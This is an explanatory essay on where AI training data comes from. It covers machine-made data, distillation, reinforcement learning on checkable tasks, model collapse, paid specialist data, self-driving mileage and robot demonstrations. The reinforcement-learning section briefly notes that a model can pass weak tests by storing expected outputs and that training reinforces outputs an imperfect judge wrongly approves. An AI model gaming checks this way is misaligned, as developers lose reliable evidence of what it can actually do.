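Information theory seems to imply that training on machine-made data shouldn't work. A standard result is that processing data can't add information about the world that the data didn't already contain. If no document in a collection records the height of a certain mountain, rewriting the documents won't reveal it.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this theory assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. Such a learner would know the best chess moves as soon as it knew the rules. Real learners have to work them out, and the results are new to them. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned only from the rules and games against itself, yet it became better than any person.

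Epiplexity is a proposed measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Researchers can estimate it roughly by training a model on the data and taking the area between the loss curve and its final level. A list of random passwords scores close to zero, because the loss never falls. A single repeated sentence also scores low, because the loss falls at once. Text with a lot to learn scores high, because the loss keeps falling for a long time. A high score doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task.

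Machine-made data can help in two ways. It can add information from outside the original text, for example from a stronger model or a test of whether a program runs. It can also contain the results of computation that make the information already in that text easier to learn.

### Rephrasing

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of machine-made text by training more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. To produce this text, a model with 7 billion parameters rewrote web pages as clear prose, turned them into questions and answers, or wrote new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web.

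At larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. With a fivefold speed-up, 20 billion tokens of the mixture reach the same loss as 100 billion tokens of web text. Only about 13 billion of those 20 billion are ordinary web text, though the rephrased part needs source pages too. When the rephrased text was written as clear prose, its best share of the mixture was about 30% at every scale tested.

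Rephrased text alone was no better than web text. One likely reason is that rephrasing slightly narrows the vocabulary, and models did badly on words that were common in the tests but rare in their training data. Web text contains more of these words, while rephrased text adds cleaner sentences.

The speed-up probably overstates what a leading developer would gain, because Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web pages. Some of the benefit came from replacing messy pages with tidy ones, which a good filter does too. Their fitted curves also suggest that machine-made text helps larger models less, and Qin and colleagues found that paraphrases lose value as models grow.

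The rewriting model doesn't have to be very strong. Rewrites by a model with 8 billion parameters were more useful than those by one with 3 billion. A model with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion model, and its clear prose was worse training data. The largest model presumably knew far more facts, so the benefit seems to come mainly from better presentation.

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained the rewriting models as well. One model rephrased each document, and another turned it into a different format, such as a question with its answer. Reinforcement learning rewarded rewrites that were well written, faithful to the source and useful for training the main model. They estimated usefulness by training a copy of the main model on a reference set of tasks and measuring how much its loss on the rewrite fell. Whenever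 the main model stopped improving, they updated the rewriters and generated a new batch.

The experiments used models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters, mostly trained on a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. The method made the original text 3.4 to 5.2 times as valuable as repeating it did. For the two larger models, the method also beat training on the same amount of new human text.

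The rewrites may have included knowledge that the source lacked, which would make that last result less surprising. The rewriters started from a model that had already learned from a much larger body of text. The reference set consisted of tasks with instructions and answers, so it may also have steered the rewrites towards the style of the nine tests of knowledge and common sense that the researchers used to compare the models, although it didn't overlap with those tests.

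### New documents from related ones

Ordinary pretraining treats every document separately, although many are closely related, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements its method. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used these relations to generate new text. They searched the training text for pairs of similar documents and trained a model to write one member of a pair when given the other. The model then wrote new documents based on randomly chosen originals.

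One original document was a forum post asking for good coffee houses in San Diego. The model used it to produce an essay about espresso machines and beans, and an article comparing the city's coffee scene with New York's. The model had no instructions for using the original, and its only outside help came from a small model that identified similar documents.

In the smallest experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters had 10 billion unique tokens and a training budget of 200 billion. The comparison model simply read the text 20 times. The new method spent 75 billion tokens of the budget on generated documents and the rest on repeating the originals. A third model trained on 200 billion unique tokens of human text. The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests:

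| Model and unique text | Repetition | With generated documents | With far more human text | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 42% |
| 3 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% | 48% |
| 6 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 58.3% | 59.6% | 60.6% | 58% |

The bottom row comes from the 2026 conference version of *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*. Its summary describes the result as up to 60% of the gain from 20 times more unique text, but in the two larger experiments, the model with the most unique text had only 482 billion unique tokens, about 10 times more.

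The percentages also make a small effect look large. In the larger experiments, all the available human text raised accuracy by only about two points, so half of that gain is about one point. Perplexity on held-out web text improved less. For the smaller model with 50 billion tokens, the generated documents improved it only about a sixth as much as the extra human text did.

Training a larger model is a simple alternative to generating documents. With 10 billion unique tokens, doubling the model to 6 billion parameters and repeating the text raised accuracy by 2.7 points, slightly more than the 2.3 points from generated documents. The larger model needed twice the training compute, but generating billions of new tokens takes compute too.

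The generated documents also contained more factual errors. An automatic check found them in 15.1% of the documents based on 10 billion tokens and 8.7% of those based on 50 billion, compared with 1.8% of real documents. In one football article, the model described a player moving to a club he had already left.

Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit to a weakness in current models. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A, and it can miss links between documents for similar reasons. Writing out those links makes them easier to learn. The method would be less useful for a model that could learn them from the original documents alone.

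### Patterns without language

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on data with no words. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells whose values change step by step, each depending on the cells around it. The researchers used grids of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible values. For every training sequence, they created a new rule by giving a tiny neural network random parameters, then applied the rule to a random starting grid. They discarded sequences that a compression program could shrink to half their size or less, because these were too simple.

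Each block of four cells became one token, so a grid took 36 tokens plus two markers, and a sequence of 2,048 tokens covered about 53 steps. Because every sequence had its own rule, a model had to work out the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one, which resembles learning a task from examples in a prompt.

After training on 164 million of these tokens, models learned ordinary text up to 1.6 times faster and ended with 4% to 6% lower perplexity. Training first on the grids worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The effect on reasoning was modest. Given 32 tries at each school mathematics problem, a model with 1.6 billion parameters solved 37.9% of them, up from 36.6%.

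Later work has cast doubt on this apparent case of useful data made from almost nothing. In October 2026, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reported a repeat of one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model, which at first gave a similar improvement of 5.4%. The researchers then shrank the random starting values of the numbers that represent tokens by a factor of 50. This one change improved the ordinary model by 9%, and training on the grids first no longer made any difference.

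In further tests with well-chosen starting values, the grids did help when a model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of language, but not when it had a billion. The grids also took extra compute, and when the researchers held total compute fixed, ordinary text gave an equal or lower loss every time, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens.

Forgetting may be part of the problem. The models lost their ability to predict the patterns soon after language training began. Mixing in the patterns throughout training prevented this but didn't significantly improve the models' predictions of language.

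The early gains therefore seem to come mostly from a weak baseline. However, Lee and colleagues found that the gains grew with model size up to 3 billion parameters, and the largest model in the new tests had 881 million. The experiment would be worth repeating at 3 billion parameters with better starting values.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation from a stronger teacher model can give a student model knowledge that its own training text lacks. After "So long and thanks for", the original text gives the student only the word "all". A teacher can also pass on its probabilities for other words, such as 33% for "the" and 15% for "your", so the student learns from a single example which other words would have been reasonable. In practice, developers often train the student on text that the teacher wrote. For example, s1 was trained on Gemini's solutions.

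Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which text generated by a teacher model was up to seven times as effective as real text, and another which found that the improvement soon levels off near the teacher's performance. A student model can still outperform its teacher, as one did in the Stanford experiments with 200 million tokens, where the two models were the same size.

Distillation makes it hard to say how much data an ability needs. If a student model learns from a billion tokens generated by a teacher model that trained on 15 trillion, counting only the student's data leaves out 15,000 times as much text. It also leaves out the demonstrations and ratings that people supplied for the teacher's post-training. Distillation can spread an ability quickly to many smaller models, but the first model with that ability must have acquired it another way.

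### Many attempts and an automatic check

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is one such way. For example, the answer to the earlier birdseed problem (one cup a day from December through February) is 90. A model might make 16 attempts and get 90 in four of them. Other attempts might leave out February and answer 62, or count it as 29 days and answer 91.

In a common version of the method, a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and the program subtracts the average score from each. If a quarter of the attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so correct attempts end up with +0.75 and wrong ones with −0.25. Training then makes every token in the correct attempts slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely. Over many problems, useful habits such as checking a sum appear more often in correct attempts, so the model picks them up.

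If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, subtracting the average score from each attempt's score leaves zero, and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. If the model never solves it, more attempts don't help. The method therefore needs problems that are hard for the model but that it can sometimes solve, which is why developers now pay for new ones.

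**How little a pass or fail reveals.** If a model passes with probability p, the result of one attempt carries at most

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.81 when it is 25% and only 0.08 when it is 1%. The 16 birdseed attempts therefore provide at most 13 bits. By comparison, Chinchilla's loss of about 1.97 corresponds to 2.8 bits of surprise per token, so a human-written solution of 500 tokens contains about 1,400 bits. Much of that is just the writer's choice of words, but it also shows each step of the reasoning, and a pass or fail doesn't.

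A million attempts provide at most a million bits of information, or 125,000 bytes, which is less than half the text of a short book. Reinforcement learning can still change a model a great deal because this information is about exactly what the developer wants to improve. The model may also already have much of what it needs, as the gains from training on a single problem suggest.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning was right. If the model counts 30 days for each of the three months, it gets every month's length wrong, but the errors cancel out and the program still rewards it for answering 90.

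**Self-play.** In a game such as chess, a program can generate its own tasks by playing against itself. Its opponent improves at the same rate, so the games stay at the right difficulty. Because wins and losses are equally likely, each result gives close to the maximum of one bit of information. AlphaZero needed tens of millions of games, but generating them required only computing time. The method relies on rules that determine who has won, which most human work lacks.

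Mathematics and code suit these experiments because some of their answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, while confirming that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. A program can compare a final answer with the correct one, run code against tests or verify each step of a formal proof. These checks take little enough computing to repeat millions of times. They aren't perfect, since a model can pass a weak set of tests by storing the expected outputs instead of solving the problem.

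Legal advice has no comparable check, and the results of a medical treatment may take years to appear. Habits learned in mathematics, such as trying another approach after a mistake, may carry over to these tasks. But training could also favour habits that suit only problems with short, definite answers. A better chatbot wouldn't show which is happening, because developers usually improve its pretraining and human feedback at the same time. Researchers could isolate the effect by giving one of two identical models extra training on mathematics and code, then asking experts to compare the models' work in other fields without knowing which model had the extra training.

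Developers can also replace the exact check with another model's judgement. Yu and Xiong did this in 2026 because no simple program can decide whether a paraphrase is good. They trained a small model to judge the faithfulness of the reformatted documents, and it agreed with a larger model's labels 95% of the time. Their results show that reinforcement learning can work with an imperfect judge. But the remaining 5% matters, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward, including outputs the judge wrongly approves.

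### Model collapse

If models are trained on other models' text, errors could build up over successive generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested this with a pretrained language model of 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then had it write a continuation of each 64-token passage to produce an artificial dataset of the same size. The next model trained on that dataset and generated another, and so on.

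The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34. Later models trained without any of the original text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When given a passage about medieval church architecture, the fifth-generation model produced an unrelated claim about translation into more than 100 languages. In another set of runs, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

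Rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact appears once in the original text, and each model reproduces the frequency of everything it reads without error. The chance that the fact is missing from the first artificial dataset is still about *e*^(−1), or 37%. No later model can recover it once it is gone, so the chance that it has vanished rises to about 73% by the fifth generation. Real models also make errors in copying frequencies.

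Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text doesn't normally replace old text, because anyone building a dataset can keep the old text and add to it. They trained a series of small models on 470 million tokens of children's stories. The loss kept rising when each generation's stories replaced the earlier ones, but it stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

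The difference is easiest to see in a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, it adds the same amount of squared error, so after ten generations the error is ten times as large. If the data accumulate, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the total. Its noise shifts the result by 1/i as much, and the squared error it adds shrinks to 1/i². The total is then at most

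1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of one generation, however long the process continues. Discarding the original but generating a larger artificial dataset each time is an intermediate case. The error grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches about 2.9 after ten generations and never stops rising.

This is good evidence that keeping the original data prevents a complete collapse, but it doesn't show that machine-made text is harmless. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so the experiment never used human text. In a similar test with pictures of faces, quality still declined slowly as data accumulated. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which accumulating too much artificial data produced a worse final model than training on real data alone. Regularly adding fresh real data is another remedy, according to research that *A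 Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reviews.

Newer tests suggest that the kind of artificial text matters. Kang and colleagues describe earlier work in which training data with as little as 1% artificial text harmed a small model. In their own experiments, which covered only one generation, they saw no such harm from rephrased web pages. But textbook chapters that a model had written from scratch raised the loss on many kinds of text, especially with small amounts of data. Yu and Xiong also found that their rewrites kept the variety of the original documents. Working from a real page probably helps a model preserve rare details that it would leave out when writing freely.

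Developers also choose which generated text to keep, whereas the models in the collapse experiments learned from everything their predecessors produced. Checking each answer or comparing the text with its source page can remove errors before they spread. Collapse is therefore a bigger danger for developers who gather unlabelled machine-written pages from the web than for those who generate text deliberately and keep the originals.

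### Which methods add information?

| Method | Information from outside the original text |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Little, unless the rewriting model adds its own knowledge |
| Related documents | Almost none |
| Abstract patterns | None about the world |
| Distillation | Whatever the teacher learned |
| Reinforcement learning | The problems and the results of the checks |
| Self-play | The rules of the game |

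Rephrased and related documents mostly present existing information better, which can still greatly reduce how much text a model needs. But a developer can't estimate the combined saving by multiplying this one by those from weight decay and ensembles, because all these methods may extract some of the same information that ordinary training misses.

Reinforcement learning can go further, but the information it adds depends on how the model's output is checked. The answer to a mathematical problem follows from the problem itself, so checking it reveals only consequences that the model hadn't worked out. Running a program on a real computer can reveal an undocumented fault. A laboratory experiment can reveal an unknown side effect of a drug, which rewriting the medical literature would not uncover. However, each experimental result takes far more time and money than checking a sum.

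## Deployed systems whose data must be bought or recorded

The web has few usable examples of some kinds of work, so companies record examples in the real world or pay people to produce them. The cost varies enormously. Tesla's customers generate billions of miles of driving data by using their cars, while a specialist may need hours to write one realistic office task. Data is hardest to get for robots, because few are useful enough yet to gather it while doing paid work.

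### What specialists produce

Suppose an AI company wants a model to review a firm's contracts before a merger. A lawyer could write such a review as a demonstration for the model to imitate. The lawyer could also write a scoring guide, called a rubric. It might give three points for spotting a clause that lets a supplier cancel after the firm is sold, and deduct two for inventing a clause. A second model then uses the rubric to score the first model's attempts.

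For work that involves several applications, engineers can build a simulated office with a mailbox, a folder of contracts and a spreadsheet. The model works in it as an employee would, and a program then scores the result by checking whether the spreadsheet has the right entries. The scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, as they do for mathematics problems.

These tasks can be very specific. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes job listings from Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply this kind of data. The companies were looking for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and management consultants to write templates for market research. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

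### What the data cost

In *A Stargate for Data* (2026), the AI researcher Will Depue estimates that total spending on outside data suppliers is roughly $7 billion a year, excluding the AI laboratories' own data teams. He also reports a rumour that Mercor, a three-year-old company, has revenue of $2 billion and a few million experts under contract. If it has three million, its revenue is about $670 per expert per year, so most of them must do very little work.

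Neither Depue nor Patel gives a price for a single task. If a specialist costs $100 an hour and a task takes ten hours to write and check, $7 billion would buy roughly seven million tasks at $1,000 each, or 70 million hours of work. By comparison, checking the 1.28 million ImageNet competition images once would have taken about 900 hours.

A thousand dollars is a lot for one example, but a model can learn from it many times. If the model makes 1,000 attempts, each attempt costs $1 for the specialist's work, plus the cost of computing.

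Some suppliers cut the cost by having experts write rules instead of labelling every example. 姚 reports that Snorkel AI, which used to sell labelling tools, now sells finished datasets, and that its revenue has grown 18-fold. Snorkel AI and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York built a model that finds patients with HER-2-positive disease for clinical trials. Experts wrote eight rules for classifying medical records, and the team refined the labelling against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The model classified 93% of cases correctly.

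### Depue's call for a larger effort

In July 2026 Depue called for a data-collection project as ambitious as Stargate, the enormous data-centre building programme. Depue argues that present methods could already automate most office work if developers had the right data. The web was a one-time supply that took decades to accumulate, and developers are using it up. They are also running short of hard tasks for reinforcement learning. Much of the remaining knowledge is in private files or people's heads, so Depue concludes that the speed of data collection will limit the speed of automation.

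Depue suggests that developers first list what data exist and what the models of 2030 will still do badly. They could then license private datasets, buy whole companies for their data, or run businesses at a loss to collect more. They could also persuade firms to stop deleting old records, even before agreeing to buy the data.

Depue expects spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. Starting from $7 billion, spending would have to grow about 14-fold in four years, or nearly double every year. Depue also calls growth of more than tenfold "quite reasonable". Tenfold growth would bring spending to $70 billion, so reaching $100 billion would require either faster growth or a large contribution from the laboratories' own teams.

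The argument is strongest for knowledge that nobody has written down. A model that learned as efficiently as a person would still have to get a company's undocumented procedures from somewhere. But it might need only a few conversations and a week of watching people work, not millions of paid examples.

One reader of the essay objected that companies with valuable records have little reason to hand them over, since doing so would help competitors buy the same advantage. The reader proposed that models instead learn on the job inside each company's systems, without sending anything back to the laboratory. This would reduce the need to collect data centrally, but the models would have to learn well from limited experience.

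IFP, a Washington think tank, is less optimistic about specialist data. It argues that paying people to write examples is costly, limited in scale, and brings only incremental improvements compared with the leaps that followed ImageNet and GPT.

Depue thinks exclusive data will also make it harder for competitors to catch up, and credits focused data collection for OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity. Patel agrees that data drive most progress but thinks competitors can catch up by training on a leading model's answers, which would explain why open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. If Patel is right, an expensive dataset may give a company an advantage for less than a year.

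### Is this labelling again?

These systems' data needs partly resemble those of earlier systems. People supply the right answers, which are expensive when they must come from specialists, and each new skill seems to need its own set of answers. The HER-2 model is a traditional narrow system.

The difference is that most of the new data go into general models, which have already learned much about law or accounting before any lawyer or accountant contributes. What a model learns from one task might also help with others. If that happened often, each new skill should require fewer experts as the collection grows. Patel's figure of hundreds of experts per skill suggests that this transfer is still weak, but companies may instead be paying for more experts to make the models more reliable.

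A small gain in reliability can justify a lot of extra data. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. Depue similarly argues that a dataset that improves results by one percentage point can be worth far more when it lets a system finish a whole job.

High spending shows that the data are worth buying, but not how much data a model needs. A company may buy 10,000 tasks because they bring in more than they cost, or because a rival will have the same ability in three months, even if 2,000 would have trained the model nearly as well. A laboratory could estimate how many tasks are needed by training copies of the model on a half, a quarter and a tenth of them, as Gulshan and colleagues did with retinal photographs.

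Depue also expects that models would be as good at accounting and legal advice as they are at programming if they had as much data. That may be too hopeful, because more data wouldn't give legal advice the automatic tests that programming has.

### Miles driven by Waymo and Tesla

Waymo, Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis. Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving, which steers a customer's car while the customer watches the road. Tesla also runs a taxi service, which is smaller than Waymo's.

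| Kind of driving | Miles | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, with no driver | 271 million | To June 2026 |
| Waymo, simulated | Billions | To February 2026 |
| Tesla, with the customer supervising | 14 billion | To August 2026 |
| Tesla taxis, unsupervised | Over 1 million | To September 2026 |
| Tesla, driven by hand in the US | Over 30 billion | Each year |

The first figure comes from Waymo's safety page, and 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix. The supervised total comes from Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, a blog post by a seller of car accessories. That total is consistent with Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026), which reported 10.1 billion miles by May and 28.8 million more every day. The figure for manually driven cars comes from Tesla's safety page.

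Tesla's unsupervised robotaxi service is growing quickly. Its reported total rose from 380,000 miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) to one million in September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but it was unclear whether this included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

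Tesla's cars have driven about 50 times as many miles with a human supervising as Waymo's have driven with no one at the wheel, but Waymo has driven far more unsupervised miles than Tesla. Total mileage is evidently a poor guide to progress. The comparison can't show how much data either approach needs, because the companies use different sensors and Waymo operates only in selected areas.

Miles driven may not all be used in training, because most driving is uneventful and a model learns very little from the thousandth hour on an empty motorway. Tesla can still collect those miles cheaply, even if most are useless, because its customers drive them anyway.

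### Waymo's scaling study

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo measured how driving models improve with more data and compute. They used 5.6 million miles of human driving in test cars and no autonomous driving. At the rate reported in May 2026, Tesla's supervised cars together cover that distance in less than five hours.

The recordings lasted about 447,000 hours. The vehicles averaged only 12.5 miles per hour because much of the driving was in busy cities. The researchers cut the recordings into 59.8 million segments of 30 seconds and took about nine overlapping examples from each, or 541 million in all.

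In each example, the model gets five seconds of history, including the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It then predicts how eight of these road users will move over the next 11 seconds. The possible movements form a fixed list, like the tokens of a language model. Nobody has to label the data, because the recording shows where each road user went.

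This works only after another system has found the road users in the camera images and laser scans. Developers traditionally train that system on images and scans in which people have drawn boxes around each car and pedestrian. A self-driving car can therefore need hand-labelled data to detect road users, even if it learns to plan its route from unlabelled recordings.

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters and fitted a formula of the same form as the Chinchilla law. The best number of parameters grew with training compute C as C^0.63, and the best number of examples grew as C^0.44. With ten times as much compute, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

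For a given amount of compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it needed far more data per parameter. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Most recorded driving is ordinary, such as going straight, so a model needs a lot of it to see unusual events. Driving may also require less stored knowledge than language, and so fewer parameters.

To test whether better predictions led to better driving, the researchers fine-tuned the models to control a simulated car. Every tenth of a second, the model generated 128 possible paths, and a program chose one for the car to follow until the next set. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Models with more pretraining compute failed less often, although the failure rate seemed to be approaching a floor.

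The floor could be a real limit, since nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do. It could also come from the overlapping examples, the limited dataset or the simplified description of each scene. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a much earlier plateau, at around 20,000 scenes, for models that learned by imitation in a different simulator. Such a plateau applies to one model and one set of tests, so it doesn't show that 20,000 scenes are enough for driving on real roads.

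Collecting more examples of rare situations may help more than recording more miles. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a 2024 study with 30,000 hours of driving, in which a larger share of these examples brought significant gains.

**Learning from other drivers.** The Waymo team also tested whether a model could learn to drive from the movements of other road users. They removed the test car's own path from the training examples, then had the model predict it. Ten miles of these recordings were worth two or three miles of complete ones. This suggests that a company could learn something about a new city from recordings of other people's driving. But all the recordings came from Waymo's own cars and sensors, and video from a roadside camera might be worth less.

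### What still limits self-driving cars

Rare events are a problem even for companies with very large fleets. If a situation comes up once in ten million miles, a dataset of 5.6 million miles has a 57% chance of not containing it. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would include about 27 cases, and Tesla's 14 billion supervised miles about 1,400.

Waymo tries to fill these gaps with simulation. Waymo (2026) describes a system that generates realistic camera images and laser scans of situations its cars have rarely or never met, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant in the road. The system builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of video. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the layout of the road, or replay a real event to see what would have happened if the car had acted differently.

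Much of the information in these scenes comes from videos unrelated to Waymo's cars, so the scenes add to what the company's own recordings contain. But a generated elephant moves as the video model predicts, and a real one may behave differently. Waymo's announcement also includes no measurement of how much the simulated scenes improve driving on real roads.

More miles of driving data don't fix every fault. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports one driver's account of a Tesla that failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly hit a train. Trains at crossings must come up many times in 14 billion miles, so if this single account is accurate, the cause is more likely to be the choice of training examples, the sensors or the model than a lack of recordings.

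The car's computer is another limit, because a car has to decide within a fraction of a second using the hardware it carries, whereas a chatbot can run on a rack of processors in a data centre. According to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the company distilled its newest driving software into a "lite" version for cars with older computers and cameras. Waymo's finding that small models suit driving helps here, because a developer can improve a small model with more training data without making it slower. However, small models probably need more data.

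### Safety figures

Judging whether all this data has produced safe driving requires reliable measurements, and the companies differ greatly in what they publish. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, and outside researchers can check it.

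Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. Carscoops reports that the company claims 5.5 million miles between major collisions for cars using its supervised driving software, against about 660,000 for US drivers overall. But the software is mostly used on highways, where crashes are less common. Customers also choose when to use it and can take over when it makes a mistake, so the figure reflects the software and the driver together. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman concludes that none of Tesla's headline claims hold up when examined.

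Tesla reported no "notable" incidents in its taxi service's first 380,000 unsupervised miles. That distance is too short to prove much, because human drivers would have a 29% chance of covering it without an injury crash at the rate Waymo gives for them in Austin, 3.25 such crashes per million miles.

DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an estimate that Tesla's Austin taxis had one crash every 57,000 miles up to January 2026. That count includes minor crashes, so it isn't comparable with Waymo's injury figure. Tesla had redacted its crash descriptions as confidential, while Waymo and the other companies in the federal database published theirs. Without the descriptions, outsiders can't tell which situations Tesla's software handles badly, or whether more data would help.

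### Recording data for robots

A robot that learns by imitation needs examples of what to do with its arms and hands. The most direct way to get them is remote operation. A person controls the robot with a joystick, gloves or a second pair of robot arms, while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. The model then learns to predict the next movement from what the cameras show. Each hour of recording takes an hour of both the operator's and the robot's time.

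Body-worn sensors can record movement data without a robot. 姚 describes how the start-up Mecka AI pays ordinary people to wear sensors and film themselves with phones as they make coffee or repair appliances. The company, which is two years old and recently raised $60 million at a valuation of $500 million, turns the recordings into datasets for makers of humanoid robots. Its method is cheaper than using a robot and works in any kitchen, but somebody still has to translate the movements of a human hand into those of a robot's hand, which may have fewer fingers and no sense of touch.

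Ordinary video costs the least because people have already uploaded so much of it. It shows what happens to objects, but not how hard a person gripped them or exactly how each joint moved.

Tesla intends to use its first Optimus humanoids to collect training data at its own "Optimus Academy", according to its July report. Its cars were useful before they could drive themselves, so customers paid for the cars that now record its driving data. But a humanoid that can't yet do any work has no customers, so its maker has to pay for both the robot and the operator.

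### How far robot data are from text

Patel writes that robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks, although developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations. Patel gives no source for that figure. To compare it with the 15 trillion tokens of text used to train Llama 3.1, we have to decide how many tokens an hour of demonstration is worth.

The table assumes three million hours. The first row uses Patel's estimate that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. The second uses Villalobos and colleagues' rate of about 30 tokens per image, at one image per second. The third counts the settings of 20 joints, recorded ten times a second.

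| What counts as data | Tokens per hour | Total tokens | Size of Llama 3.1's text by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the same time | 2,500 | 7.5 billion | 2,000 times larger |
| One image per second | 108,000 | 324 billion | 46 times larger |
| Joint settings | 720,000 | 2.2 trillion | 7 times larger |

The gap could therefore be from sevenfold to two-thousandfold, depending on the unit. Sevenfold is probably too optimistic, because a joint hardly moves in a tenth of a second and most of its settings repeat the last one. None of the rows accounts for variety, so a million hours of picking up the same cup would count as much as a million hours in different homes.

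Closing the gap might be affordable on the middle measure. It would take about 139 million hours of recordings in total, or a year of full-time work for nearly 70,000 people. At $20 an hour, their wages would total $2.8 billion, well under half of what Depue thinks developers already spend on outside data suppliers each year. On the first measure, the wages would be $120 billion. Neither sum includes the cost of equipment.

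Robots may also need a different amount of data than language models do. Baniodeh and colleagues think their results could matter for robotics if similar planning tasks also work best with small models and large datasets. Researchers could also adapt their experiment with other drivers by removing the robot's own movements from a dataset, training on the people around it, and measuring how many hours of watching people match one hour of remote operation. Robots would probably need more hours of watching than cars do, because one car moves much like another, while a robot's arm can differ a great deal from a person's.

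### Cost, checking and transfer

| | Office work | Driving | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an example | Often hours of a specialist's time | Very low for cars already on the road | An operator's time, and often a robot's |
| Checking the result | A program or a rubric | Human driving, simulation and crash records | Cameras, sensors or a person |
| Transfer to new tasks | Possible within one general model, but hard to measure | Good between similar roads, less certain elsewhere | Difficult between different bodies |

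Examples of office work are the most expensive, but a model can practise on each one thousands of times without anyone watching. A robot practising in the real world can break a plate, and someone has to put the objects back before it tries again. Simulation avoids both problems, but simulated cloth or food may not behave like the real thing.

Checking whether a simulated car hit something is easy, but confirming that a driving system is safer than people takes a great deal of real driving. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about one serious injury crash every five million miles, so even over a 50-million-mile test, human drivers would be expected to have only about ten such crashes to compare against.

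The cost of collecting robotics data could fall quickly once a robot does even one job well enough to sell. Customers would then pay for the robots that record the data, as Tesla's customers pay for its cars. However, a robot that only folds towels would mostly collect data on folding towels.

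## Comparisons with how much data people need

People learn to talk, reason and do a job from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model trains on. This is the best evidence that general ability doesn't require trillions of words. But the size of the gap depends heavily on what we count as data, and researchers disagree about whether current methods could close it.

### Words heard and tokens read

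In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Frank (2023) estimated that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. Over 20 years, that comes to between 30 million and 200 million words. A keen reader adds about 10 million words a year, which could bring the total to 400 million.

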